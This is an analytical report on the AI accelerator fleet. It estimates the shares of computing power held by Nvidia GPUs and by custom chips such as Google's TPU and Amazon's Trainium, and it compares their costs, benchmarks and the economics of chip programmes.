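# Custom chips and Nvidia GPUs in the AI accelerator fleet of 2030: forecasts and consequences

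## What the accelerator fleet is and how its shares are counted

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built to run the arithmetic of AI models. Training a model and then running it for users (inference) both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator performs thousands of those multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor performs a few. Nvidia, a US company that started out in graphics chips, designs most of the accelerators in use. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI now have their own accelerators, and forecasters disagree about how much of the world's AI computing power these chips will supply in 2030. They disagree partly because they expect different futures, and partly because they group the chips differently or count different things.

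### GPUs and ASICs

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a programmable processor with many small cores that run the same instruction on different data. Recent GPUs also contain Tensor Cores, which only multiply matrices. In their review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) credit the GPU's lead above all to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, because its libraries and compilers make it hard for customers to leave.

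An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip designed for a narrower range of work than a GPU. Google's TPU, the longest-running AI ASIC, is built around a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The chip can therefore fetch a number from memory once and use it many times, which saves energy and silicon. However, an ASIC is less flexible than a GPU because it has less other hardware to use when model designers adopt operations that do not suit the grid.

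In practice, the two designs have become more similar. GPUs can contain fixed matrix units, called Tensor Cores, and the peak speeds are close. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for Google's TPU v7, also called Ironwood, and about 5,000 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A chip's design also doesn't determine who can get it. Cerebras, a start-up whose processor fills an entire silicon wafer, supplies outside customers as Nvidia does, although its chip is nothing like a GPU.

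### Merchant chips and custom chips

The distinction that matters for 2030 is therefore mainly commercial, based on who controls the design and who may buy the chip. A merchant chip is an accelerator that its designer sells to any permitted buyer, as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei do. A custom ASIC, which vendors also call an XPU, is an accelerator designed by or for a company that mainly uses it itself or rents out its use. Five programmes make up most of the custom side.

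- Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) is in its seventh generation, with an eighth arriving. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs and rents them out through its cloud.
- Amazon's Trainium handles both training and inference, and its largest user is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The third generation became generally available in December 2025.
- Meta's MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) does inference for Facebook and Instagram. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of them, mostly older and weak by current standards.
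- Microsoft's Maia had a poor start, as the first version never ran production AI services at scale. Maia 200, deployed in January 2026, runs OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Copilot.
- OpenAI agreed with the chip company Broadcom in October 2025 on 10 gigawatts of accelerators of its own. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, from September 2026, reports that Broadcom has started shipping the first generation.

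### From designer to user

Few of these companies take a chip from design to production alone. Google sets the TPU's overall architecture. Broadcom, its main design partner, turns that architecture into a chip that can be manufactured and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading accelerators. TSMC joins the finished silicon to high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and Google buys the chips from Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Broadcom spends roughly $4,600 to $5,500 to make a TPU v7 and sells it to Google for about $12,000. Amazon does more of the work itself, through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, and leaves smaller and less lucrative roles to its design partners, Marvell and Alchip.

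Custom chips and merchant chips such as Nvidia's GPUs rely on TSMC and the same memory makers, so when memory or packaging runs short, an extra TPU can mean one fewer Nvidia GPU. Huawei is the main exception because US export controls pushed its Ascend chips into a separate manufacturing chain, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains.

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium chips that belong to Amazon, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and to Google, which is itself one of the largest owners. The same companies can therefore rank differently depending on whether chips are counted by designer, owner or user, and the custom share is counted by designer.

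### Shipments and the fleet

Shipments are the accelerators delivered in a given period. The fleet is every accelerator delivered and still in service at a given date. No one publishes a direct count of the fleet, so the usual substitute is cumulative shipments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the most detailed public dataset, tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, so its totals include some that are not yet running. It also does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

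How much this matters depends on how fast shipments grow. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of short findings, estimates that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate held steady, chips delivered in the last twelve months would make up 60% of all the computing power ever delivered, and those delivered in the last twenty-four months 84%. Retirements would then have little effect, and a supplier's share of the fleet would follow its share of shipments with a short lag. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the last twenty-four months would account for only 56%. Older chips would make up more of the fleet, and their lifespan, which is disputed, would matter more. In either case, a supplier whose share of shipments first reached half in 2030 would have designed less than half of the 2030 fleet.

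### Chips, servers, dollars and watts

Chip counts depend on what counts as a GPU. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that six million Blackwell GPUs had shipped, but Epoch AI points out that he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the total was three million chips in the usual sense. A bigger problem is that chip counts give a small inference chip the same weight as a flagship. At the end of 2025, Nvidia had about half of all units but over 66% of the computing power.

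Servers vary even more. A standard H100 server holds 8 GPUs, Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72, and Amazon's largest Trainium3 system holds 144 chips. A share of "AI servers" means little unless the forecaster defines a server.

Dollar figures include chip sellers' profit margins. Nvidia's prices include a gross margin of around 75%. Google pays Broadcom a smaller margin, and Amazon pays less still. A Trainium2 costs Amazon an estimated $4,000 or so, while an H100 costs well over $20,000, yet the Trainium2 has two-thirds of the H100's speed on paper. Custom chips' share of spending is therefore much lower than their share of computing power. Dollar totals are also hard to compare because some cover only the chips and others add servers, networking and buildings.

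Companies now commonly state the size of accelerator contracts in watts. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic's April 2026 agreement for TPU capacity is for roughly 3.5 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, a data centre draws about twice the rated power of the accelerators inside it, so a figure in gigawatts can be out by a factor of two if the parties do not say whether they mean the chips or the whole site.

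### H100-equivalents

The measure closest to what the 2030 question asks is computing power, and the common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. For a number N of identical chips:

H100e = N × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

A TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s are about 2.3 million H100e. "Dense" excludes structured sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the numbers in a regular pattern. Vendors' headline figures often assume this shortcut, which doubles them. Epoch AI understands that 8-bit precision is widely used for inference and for training at the major laboratories. Another precision would usually give similar ratios, because halving the bits tends to double the speed of every chip. One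 exception is Meta's MTIA 400, which runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 and would therefore count for more in a 4-bit comparison.

Unit shipments and computing power can grow at different rates even within a single product line. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Measured in H100e, shipments doubled to 2 million because the mix had shifted to more powerful chips.

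H100e is a figure from the specification sheet, and useful work can fall far below it. The main reason is memory. When a language model writes its answer it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. Engineers describe the limit with the roofline formula:

achievable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

P is the chip's peak speed, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches. An H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second. When it serves one user with 8-bit weights, it performs about two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition, which limits it to 6.7 trillion operations per second, or about a third of one percent of its peak. Operators reach much higher speeds by serving many users together, because the chip then uses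 each fetched weight in more operations. But each user has a separate cache of the conversation so far, and Patel and Singh stress that memory still limits the part of the job that reads those caches, however large the batch.

The table lists peak speed and memory bandwidth for several chips relative to the H100, which is set to 1. The ratios are calculated from the specifications in Patel and Singh's review. For the B200 and the MI300X, the 8-bit speed is taken to be twice the 16-bit speed.

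| Chip | Kind | Peak 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | merchant | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | merchant | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| AMD MI300X | merchant | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Google TPU v7 | custom | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | custom | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | custom | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so each counts as one H100e. Measuring by memory bandwidth instead would give more weight to the H200 and Amazon's chips, and slightly less to Google's. On these figures, H100e is not consistently biased towards either merchant or custom chips, which makes it somewhat more reliable for estimating the split between them.

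Software and networking widen the gap further. In independent benchmarking cited by Patel and Singh, AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion 16-bit operations per second out of an advertised 1,307 trillion, and ran slower than an H100, which has a lower advertised peak. Tight links between chips can instead make a system faster, relative to H100s, than peak speeds suggest. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, measured Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack at up to 55 times the performance of H100s when each user received 75 tokens per second, although the ratio of peak speeds is only about 2.5. This is an upper bound at one operating point, but it shows that H100e can be a very poor guide to inference performance.

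Epoch AI says the conversions are approximate and most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. In November 2026 it introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e is still the better unit for comparing shares over time, mainly because the data exist for it.

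### Borderline cases

Three kinds of chip fit the merchant and custom labels badly.

How the TPU is classified affects the most computing power. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Google would begin selling TPU systems to outside customers and that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. By September 2026 Broadcom was delivering Ironwood TPUs for Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. A TPU counts as custom no matter who uses it, because Google controls the design and decides who can have it. The drawback of this rule is that a TPU used by Anthropic may replace an Nvidia sale, much as an AMD chip would. If outside buyers took most of Google's TPUs, "merchant" would be more accurate. Outside sales also affect counts by owner and by dollar value. Epoch AI has so far counted Google as the owner of every TPU, but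 plans to revisit this. Dollar totals will rise if outside buyers pay more per chip than Google does, even if computing power stays the same.

Huawei's Ascend chips count as merchant because Huawei sells them to other Chinese companies, although it also uses some in a data centre of its own in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's almost entirely Chinese market and separate supply chain affect how many chips it can ship, but not how they are classified.

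The last case is an Nvidia chip that is not a GPU. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the inference technology of Groq, a start-up, for a reported $20 billion or so, and hired its founder and core engineers. Groq's processor is an ASIC without high-bandwidth memory. It keeps everything in a small, very fast memory on the chip and follows a schedule that the compiler fixes in advance. Any chip that Nvidia builds on this design and offers for general sale counts as a merchant chip and belongs in Nvidia's share. H100e is a poor measure of such a chip. Groq needed about 576 of its first-generation chips, some 220 H100e by peak speed, to serve a 70-billion-parameter model that fits in the memory of a single MI300X, but each user got answers roughly ten times as fast as from an H100.

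## Shares of the computing power installed so far

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold AI accelerators totaling about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips accounted for roughly 65% of that computing power and Google's for about 18%. AMD, Amazon and Huawei followed, in that order, each with a single-digit share. Some of these chips were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operational total at about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. Installation delays affect the total much more than the shares, because the mix of suppliers changes slowly from one quarter to the next.

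### The custom share at the end of 2025

Google's 18% is most of the custom share, and Amazon supplies nearly all of the rest. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100e, so:

Amazon: 1.4 million ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.93 million H100e, or 4.7% of 20 million

Custom share: 18% + 4.7% ≈ 23%

The custom share leaves out some of Amazon's chips. Amazon shipped between 200,000 and a million older Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, each with only about 30% of a Trainium2's speed. Trainium3 arrived in December 2025, and Epoch AI does not model it for that year. Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3s in 2025. Including all of these and the highest estimate of older chips would raise the custom share by about two percentage points.

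Epoch AI leaves out Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia because both companies make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Most of Meta's chips are also weak. Even 500,000 chips with a fifth of an H100's speed would add only half a percentage point to the custom share. Epoch AI thinks all the designers it leaves out probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If they accounted for the full 10% and all their chips were custom, the custom share would be about 30%. This case is very unlikely because the group includes merchant suppliers such as Intel and Cerebras.

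Errors in the TPU estimate matter more than these omissions. Google doesn't publish TPU volumes, so Epoch AI infers them from Broadcom's revenue and estimated prices. Its 90% intervals typically run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it. If the TPU total were wrong by that much, the custom share could be anywhere from 18% to 29%. Epoch AI's *Changelog* already records a 36% increase in estimated TPU computing power in January 2026, and a cut in Trainium2 volumes from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March, after Amazon's disclosure. Applied to the 23% figure, the TPU revision adds about four percentage points and the Trainium revision subtracts nearly three.

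### Why Nvidia's share appears to fall from 100%

In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's share of installed computing power falls from 100% in early 2022 to about 65% at the end of 2025. Much of this fall occurs because the data covers Nvidia from 2022, Google only from 2023 and the other designers only from 2024. Google had been using TPUs for years before the dataset included it, and Amazon and Huawei also had their own accelerators before they were added.

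In the quarterly figures from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped fell from 84% in the last quarter of 2023 to 62% in the first quarter of 2024. Nearly all of this drop is an artefact, because the data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024. If only Nvidia and Google are counted in both quarters, Nvidia's share falls from 84% to 82%.

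Google has gained on Nvidia only since late 2023. Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined computing power rose from 79% in the first quarter of that year to 87% in the third, as H100 sales grew rapidly. It had fallen to 82% by the third quarter of 2024, and later estimates imply 75% at the end of 2025 and 71% in the second quarter of 2026.

The artefact affects cumulative shares for longer, because the early Nvidia-only years stay in the total. Nvidia's cumulative share fell from 87% at the end of 2023 to about 70% by September 2024, although its share of new shipments barely changed over those three quarters. Epoch AI starts its comparison of hyperscalers' holdings in 2024, partly because totals based on less than a year of TPU data are unstable.

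The level at the end of 2025 is much less affected. Nvidia's sales in 2022 and 2023 total about 1.4 million H100e, or 7% of the 20 million. Its rivals' sales in those years are unlikely to add more than one or two percentage points to the custom share.

### Shares of shipments from 2024 to 2026

Shipments since 2024 give a more reliable trend, because the data cover all five designers throughout that time. The table gives each designer's share of the computing power shipped in three periods.

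| Designer | First three quarters of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 63–65% | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| Google | about 14% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| Amazon | 6–9% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| AMD | 10–11% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Huawei | 4% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Custom (Google and Amazon) | 20–22% | 26.5% | 30.0% |

The 2024 column corrects Epoch AI's quarterly figures, which Epoch AI compiled before it cut its Trainium2 estimate. The column uses the later figure of about 300,000 Trainium2 chips for 2024, spread evenly over the year, and gives ranges because the number of older Amazon chips is uncertain. Without the correction, Nvidia's share would start at 61% and appear to rise slightly by 2026. The shares for late 2025 are calculated from the H100e totals in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which lists 2.96 million for Nvidia and 976,000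 for Google. Epoch AI's estimates for the second quarter of 2026 come from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*.

The custom share of shipments rose by eight to ten points in about two years, and all of the rise came from Google. AMD and Amazon lost the most share as Google grew, although Amazon was shipping more computing power than before. Nvidia's share hardly changed. According to Hindustan Times, it has been at least 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025. It has therefore been lower at times than in either of the recent periods in the table, and a difference of two or three points is probably noise.

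The custom share has therefore grown without yet reducing Nvidia's share much. Google can't keep taking share from AMD and Amazon for long, because those two together had less than 9% of shipments by the second quarter of 2026. For the custom share to go well beyond 35 or 40% by 2030, most of the further gain has to come from Nvidia's share.

Google's share was probably still rising after that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a doubling of Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter, while the whole industry would have grown about 26% that quarter if it kept growing 2.5 times a year. However, Broadcom's fiscal quarters end about two months before calendar quarters, so if the doubling is measured in fiscal quarters, some of it is already in the table's last column.

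### The stock in mid-2026

The custom share of the stock is also rising, because custom chips make up a larger share of new shipments than of the existing stock. Cumulative sales were about 12 million H100e in mid-2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, grew 2.6-fold over the next year, which gives about 31 million. Roughly 11 million of that arrived in the first half of 2026. If custom chips made up between 26.5% and 30% of those shipments, as in the quarters on either side of the gap, their share of the stock was 24 to 25% by the end of June, and Nvidia's was still about 65%.

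Nvidia's lead is larger for some kinds of work, such as serving AI agents. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports shares by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, so memory and the links between chips strongly affect the result. In mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell generation supplied about 73% of the world's capacity by this index, compared with 50% of the world's peak computing power. The TPU v7 supplied about 14%. All other chips, including Nvidia's older GPUs, made up the remaining 13%, so the custom share was between 14% and 27%, and probably below its share in H100e.

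The index is based on hardware specifications and does not account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If TPUs come closer to their predicted throughput, the index overstates Nvidia's lead.

### Reported revenues for 2026

Revenue is easier to establish than computing power because companies report it. *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data centre business took in $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, 117% more than a year earlier. Hindustan Times puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue for its quarter to August at $16.7 billion, more than triple the figure a year earlier. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that its chip operation would bring in more than $25 billion a year as a standalone business, according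 to Mint's *Nvidia's trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*.

Nvidia's and Broadcom's figures both include networking equipment. Computing products have made up 80 to 85% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in recent years, and custom accelerators made up 65 to 70% of Broadcom's AI chip revenue in 2024 and 2025. If those proportions still hold, Nvidia took in $71–76 billion for computing, between six and seven times the $11–12 billion Broadcom took in for custom accelerators. Nvidia shipped only about 2.5 times as much computing power as Google. The revenue gap is wider mainly because Nvidia charges far more for the same peak speed. Broadcom's total also includes accelerators for customers other than Google, so the revenue gap would be even wider if only TPUs were counted.

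Revenue growth is a better guide than revenue level. Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose from less than 14% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to 19% in a year. This supports the estimated rise in Google's share, but it isn't independent evidence, because Epoch AI builds its TPU and Nvidia estimates from the same company accounts. Price changes can also distort the comparison. Mint reports that Nvidia has told some of its largest customers to expect price increases of more than 15% on many AI servers, so part of its future revenue growth will come from higher prices rather than extra computing power.

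Amazon's $25 billion is a poor measure of its share of installed computing power. The figure covers the whole chip operation, and Amazon earns Trainium revenue by renting out computing time, while Nvidia sells its hardware outright. At Epoch AI's estimate of $4,000 a chip, all 1.4 million Trainium2 chips cost Amazon about $5.6 billion. A year of revenue at the July rate would be more than four times that amount.

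Companies' comparisons with one another are also hard to interpret. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, said in September 2026 that Google's TPU sales were twice those of its nearest hyperscaler rival, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Google shipped more than five times as much computing power as Amazon in the second quarter. Both can be true if Kurian was referring only to business with outside customers, since Google uses many of its TPUs itself.

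Dollar shares also explain the much higher figures for Nvidia in the press. The Indian Express' *Amazon and Google eat into Nvidia's AI chip supremacy* gives Nvidia 92% of the market for AI chips and puts its 2025 revenue from them at nearly $200 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs that year. Adding $4–5 billion for Amazon's Trainium2 and a similar amount for AMD's accelerators leaves Nvidia with about 90% of the total. Nvidia can therefore have around 90% of the spending and two-thirds of the computing power in the same year.

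## Cost and performance: why large buyers build chips and still buy Nvidia's

Nvidia's high prices are the main reason its biggest customers design their own chips. They still buy from Nvidia because the chip's price is only part of the cost of useful computing.

### What buyers save by avoiding Nvidia's margin

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, costs about $6,400 to make. Nvidia sells most B200s in GB200 systems, which pair two GPUs with an ordinary processor, for $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, which means it charges about four times the production cost. The GB200 price is more than four times the B200's production cost because it also covers the processor and some other server parts. Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7 that costs Broadcom around $5,000 to make. Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs is probably about 60%, which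 would make the price two and a half times the production cost.

The TPU v7 and the B200 cost similar amounts to make, roughly $2,200 and $2,800 respectively per H100e of computing power. Google's saving therefore comes mostly from paying a lower margin and much less from a cheaper design.

The table shows Epoch AI's estimated price for each chip divided by its H100e. The Trainium2 figure is based on the chip's cost to Amazon. The GB200 counts as 2.5 H100e, more than a standalone B200, because its rated speed is about 10% higher.

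| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $6,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | 1.3 | $7,700–11,500 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 | $13,200–16,800 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | 2.5 | $15,200–19,600 |

On these figures, a GB200 costs 2.5 to 3.2 times as much per H100e as a TPU v7. The MI300X is also a merchant chip, but its price is much closer to the custom chips', so the premium is specific to Nvidia.

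Chip prices exclude the cost of the buyer's design staff and software engineers, and Epoch AI's TPU price also excludes networking. Comparing finished racks narrows the gap. *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), values 400,000 TPU v7s in finished racks at about $10 billion, which is $25,000 per chip, or $10,900 per H100e. Estimates for Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack run from $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, or $14,400 to $19,600 per H100e. Per H100e, the Nvidia rack is only 1.3 to 1.8 times as expensive.

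Buyers also pay for power, cooling and maintenance. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs at $1.013 million, or about $127,000 per GPU. At Epoch AI's price for the GB300, the GPU itself accounts for about a third of that. The largest operators probably pay less for the rest. Patel and colleagues estimate that a TPU v7 costs Google 44% less to own and run than a GB200, or nearly 40% less after adjusting for the TPU's slightly lower peak speed. A customer that rents TPUs from Google saves up to about 30% per chip.

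Google is also trying to pay Broadcom less. Broadcom usually buys the high-bandwidth memory and adds 15 to 20% to its price, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). For the TPU 8t, its new training chip, Google designs the computing die and buys the memory itself, while MediaTek supplies the die that handles input and output. At Epoch AI's estimate of $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the mark-up on the 192 gigabytes in a TPU v7 would be about $290 to $770, so avoiding it on a million chips would save about $0.3–0.8 billion.

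### When a chip programme pays for itself

A programme saves money when its fixed cost is smaller than the total saving on the chips:

F < N × (w × M − C)

F is the fixed cost of design and software, N is the number of custom chips, M is the price of a merchant chip and C is the price of a custom one. The factor w is the useful work a custom chip does as a fraction of the merchant chip's. It depends on the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds and on how much of its peak each chip achieves in practice.

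Companies rarely disclose F. One rough guide is the $987 million or so that Meta paid Broadcom in 2024, when its own chip programme was small. That sum includes the chips, so it overstates the design bill, but it excludes Meta's own engineers. Suppose F is $1 billion, M is $37,500 (the middle of the GB200 range) and C is $12,000 (the TPU v7). If both chips achieve the same fraction of their peak, w is 0.92:

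Saving per chip: 0.92 × $37,500 − $12,000 = $22,500

Chips needed: $1 billion ÷ $22,500 ≈ 44,000

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom has recently supplied about 800,000 TPUs a quarter. At that pace, a buyer on Google's scale would pass the break-even point of 44,000 chips in five days. If the programme's fixed cost, F, were $10 billion, breaking even would take about seven weeks. A company that needs 20,000 chips a year would save $450 million on chips but still make a net loss of $550 million on the programme.

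Poor software changes the result more than a high design cost does. If the TPUs achieve only half the fraction of peak performance that the Nvidia chips do, the saving falls to about $5,000 per chip and the break-even point rises to about 190,000 chips. If they achieve about a third of that fraction, the saving disappears and the programme cannot recover its design cost at any volume. The example also somewhat overstates the TPU's advantage, because the GB200 price includes server parts that the TPU price does not.

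Patel and colleagues apply the same test to hourly costs. They assume that a GB300 spends 30% of its peak arithmetic on training the model, and that Anthropic rents TPUs from Google at $1.60 an hour. Anthropic then breaks even if its TPUs reach 19%. Google, which pays less, breaks even at 15%. Patel and colleagues think Anthropic can reach 40%, though they have not measured this. At 40%, Anthropic's cost per useful operation would be 52% lower.

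### What independent tests have found

The first outside test of the TPU v7 came in September 2026, in another SemiAnalysis report, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026). The test used Qwen3.5 397B, an open model, with 8-bit numbers, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. With each user receiving 100 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU v7, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. At 20 tokens per second, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. But users waited 5.4 seconds for the first token on the TPU, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 seconds on the B300.

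These results use a buyer's estimated cost of owning the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* repeats the slower test using Google's own cost, which increases the TPU's lead over the B200 from 50% to 77%. Google could therefore considerably cut the prices it charges outside customers.

Three things limit the TPU's win. First, Google's engineers had tuned the software for this model, and the version they used was still in private testing. Second, the test ran at 8 bits, which suits the TPU because it has no native 4-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware lists the same 8-bit speed for the B300 as for the B200 but 50% more at 4 bits, so the test leaves out the main speed gain of the more expensive B300. Third, each chip both read prompts and wrote answers, while large operators often give those jobs to separate groups of chips. When Ibarra and colleagues split the jobs this way on a 72-GPU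 GB300 rack and compared it with TPUs that could not split them, Nvidia led by about 30% per dollar at medium response times. The TPU was competitive at very short and very long ones.

Results for older TPUs conflict, largely because of prices and software. In late 2025, according to Aigazine, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put the cost of a million tokens from Llama 3.3 70B at $5.13 on a TPU v6e, $2.24 on an MI300X and $1.06 on an H100. Patel and colleagues objected that the TPU software was only a couple of months old and that no major customer pays close to the list price of $2.70 an hour.

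The TPU can also be cheaper at list prices. In *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU*, Kishnani, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to write hardware-description code on 10,000 examples. Four TPU v5p chips finished in 3.3 hours for $56, while two H100s took 5.4 hours and cost $119. Google's cloud charges about $11 an hour per H100, but Spheron, a GPU rental company, offered one for $2.98 an hour in November 2026. At that price the GPU run would have cost $32, so the TPU's cost advantage in this test depends on where the customer rents the GPUs.

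There is little evidence on Trainium's cost and performance. devfloor9's *Llama 4 FM Serving Benchmark* (2026), one practitioner's test on Amazon's cloud, found that Trainium2 delivered 83% of an H100's throughput at 41% of the cost on Llama 4 Scout. The H100 produced a first token fastest. According to Spheron, nobody had published an independent comparison of Trainium3 with Nvidia's H200 or B200 as of July 2026.

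AMD's results depend heavily on the workload. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200 Infographic 2* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X produces 1.4 to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 on three open models. Much of this advantage comes from rental prices, which were $4.71 an hour for the AMD chip and $7.80 for Nvidia's. On Kimi-K2.6, the largest of the three models, the B200 was faster. Signal65 ran the AMD tests on a cloud that specialises in AMD hardware, so the comparison isn't clearly independent. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, which covers the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second, the MI355X could not reach the required speed. Nvidia's B300 reached it at $1.41 per million tokens, while Nvidia's GB200 rack cost $5.92, so even chips from the same generation can differ fourfold in cost on one workload.

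Software updates change these rankings quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* reports that the cost of running a smaller DeepSeek model has fallen 56% on the B300 since early October and 40% on the MI355X since mid-October. A 2026 benchmark is therefore weak evidence about costs in 2030.

### The case for Nvidia

Nvidia's software advantage begins in research, where most new work uses its chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for 91% of the mentions of AI chips in this year's open research papers. Closed laboratories publish little about their hardware, so this figure is a better measure of researchers' habits than of the fleet. But new open models usually run well on Nvidia chips on the day of release, while engineers have to adapt them for other chips. Kishnani and colleagues had to rename parts of the model,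 correct how the software divided it among chips, rebuild the data pipeline and write their own program to convert the finished model. Spheron says a move to Trainium or TPUs takes several weeks.

Flexibility matters most when model designs change. The TPU v7 multiplies numbers in blocks 256 wide and fills unused space with zeros. If a model's attention heads (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones) are 128 numbers wide, the attention steps can run at no more than half of the TPU's peak speed. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have heads 64 wide, which limits those steps to a quarter. GPUs work in smaller blocks and lose almost nothing. Rewriting a custom chip's software can't change its block width, so each generation's performance depends partly on how well its designers predicted the dimensions of future models.

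An Nvidia GPU also keeps its value when its owner no longer needs it, because many other companies can use it. An H100, which first shipped in 2022, would bring in about $26,000 before power and other costs if it were rented out all year at Spheron's price. Nvidia charged roughly that much for one in 2025. Amazon and Meta have no comparable outside market for used Trainium or MTIA chips. Spheron says customers can rent custom chips only from the company that built them, though TPUs are now an exception because Google sells them to other companies.

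Nvidia releases better chips so often that a custom chip can lose its price advantage if it arrives late. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 from 2016, an average improvement of nearly 50% a year. At that rate, a delay of two to three years would eliminate a price advantage per H100e as large as the TPU v7's. Google has narrowed its lag, releasing the TPU v6e two years after the H100 and the TPU v7 about one year after Blackwell. SemiAnalysis expects Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, to reach volume production faster than Blackwell did.

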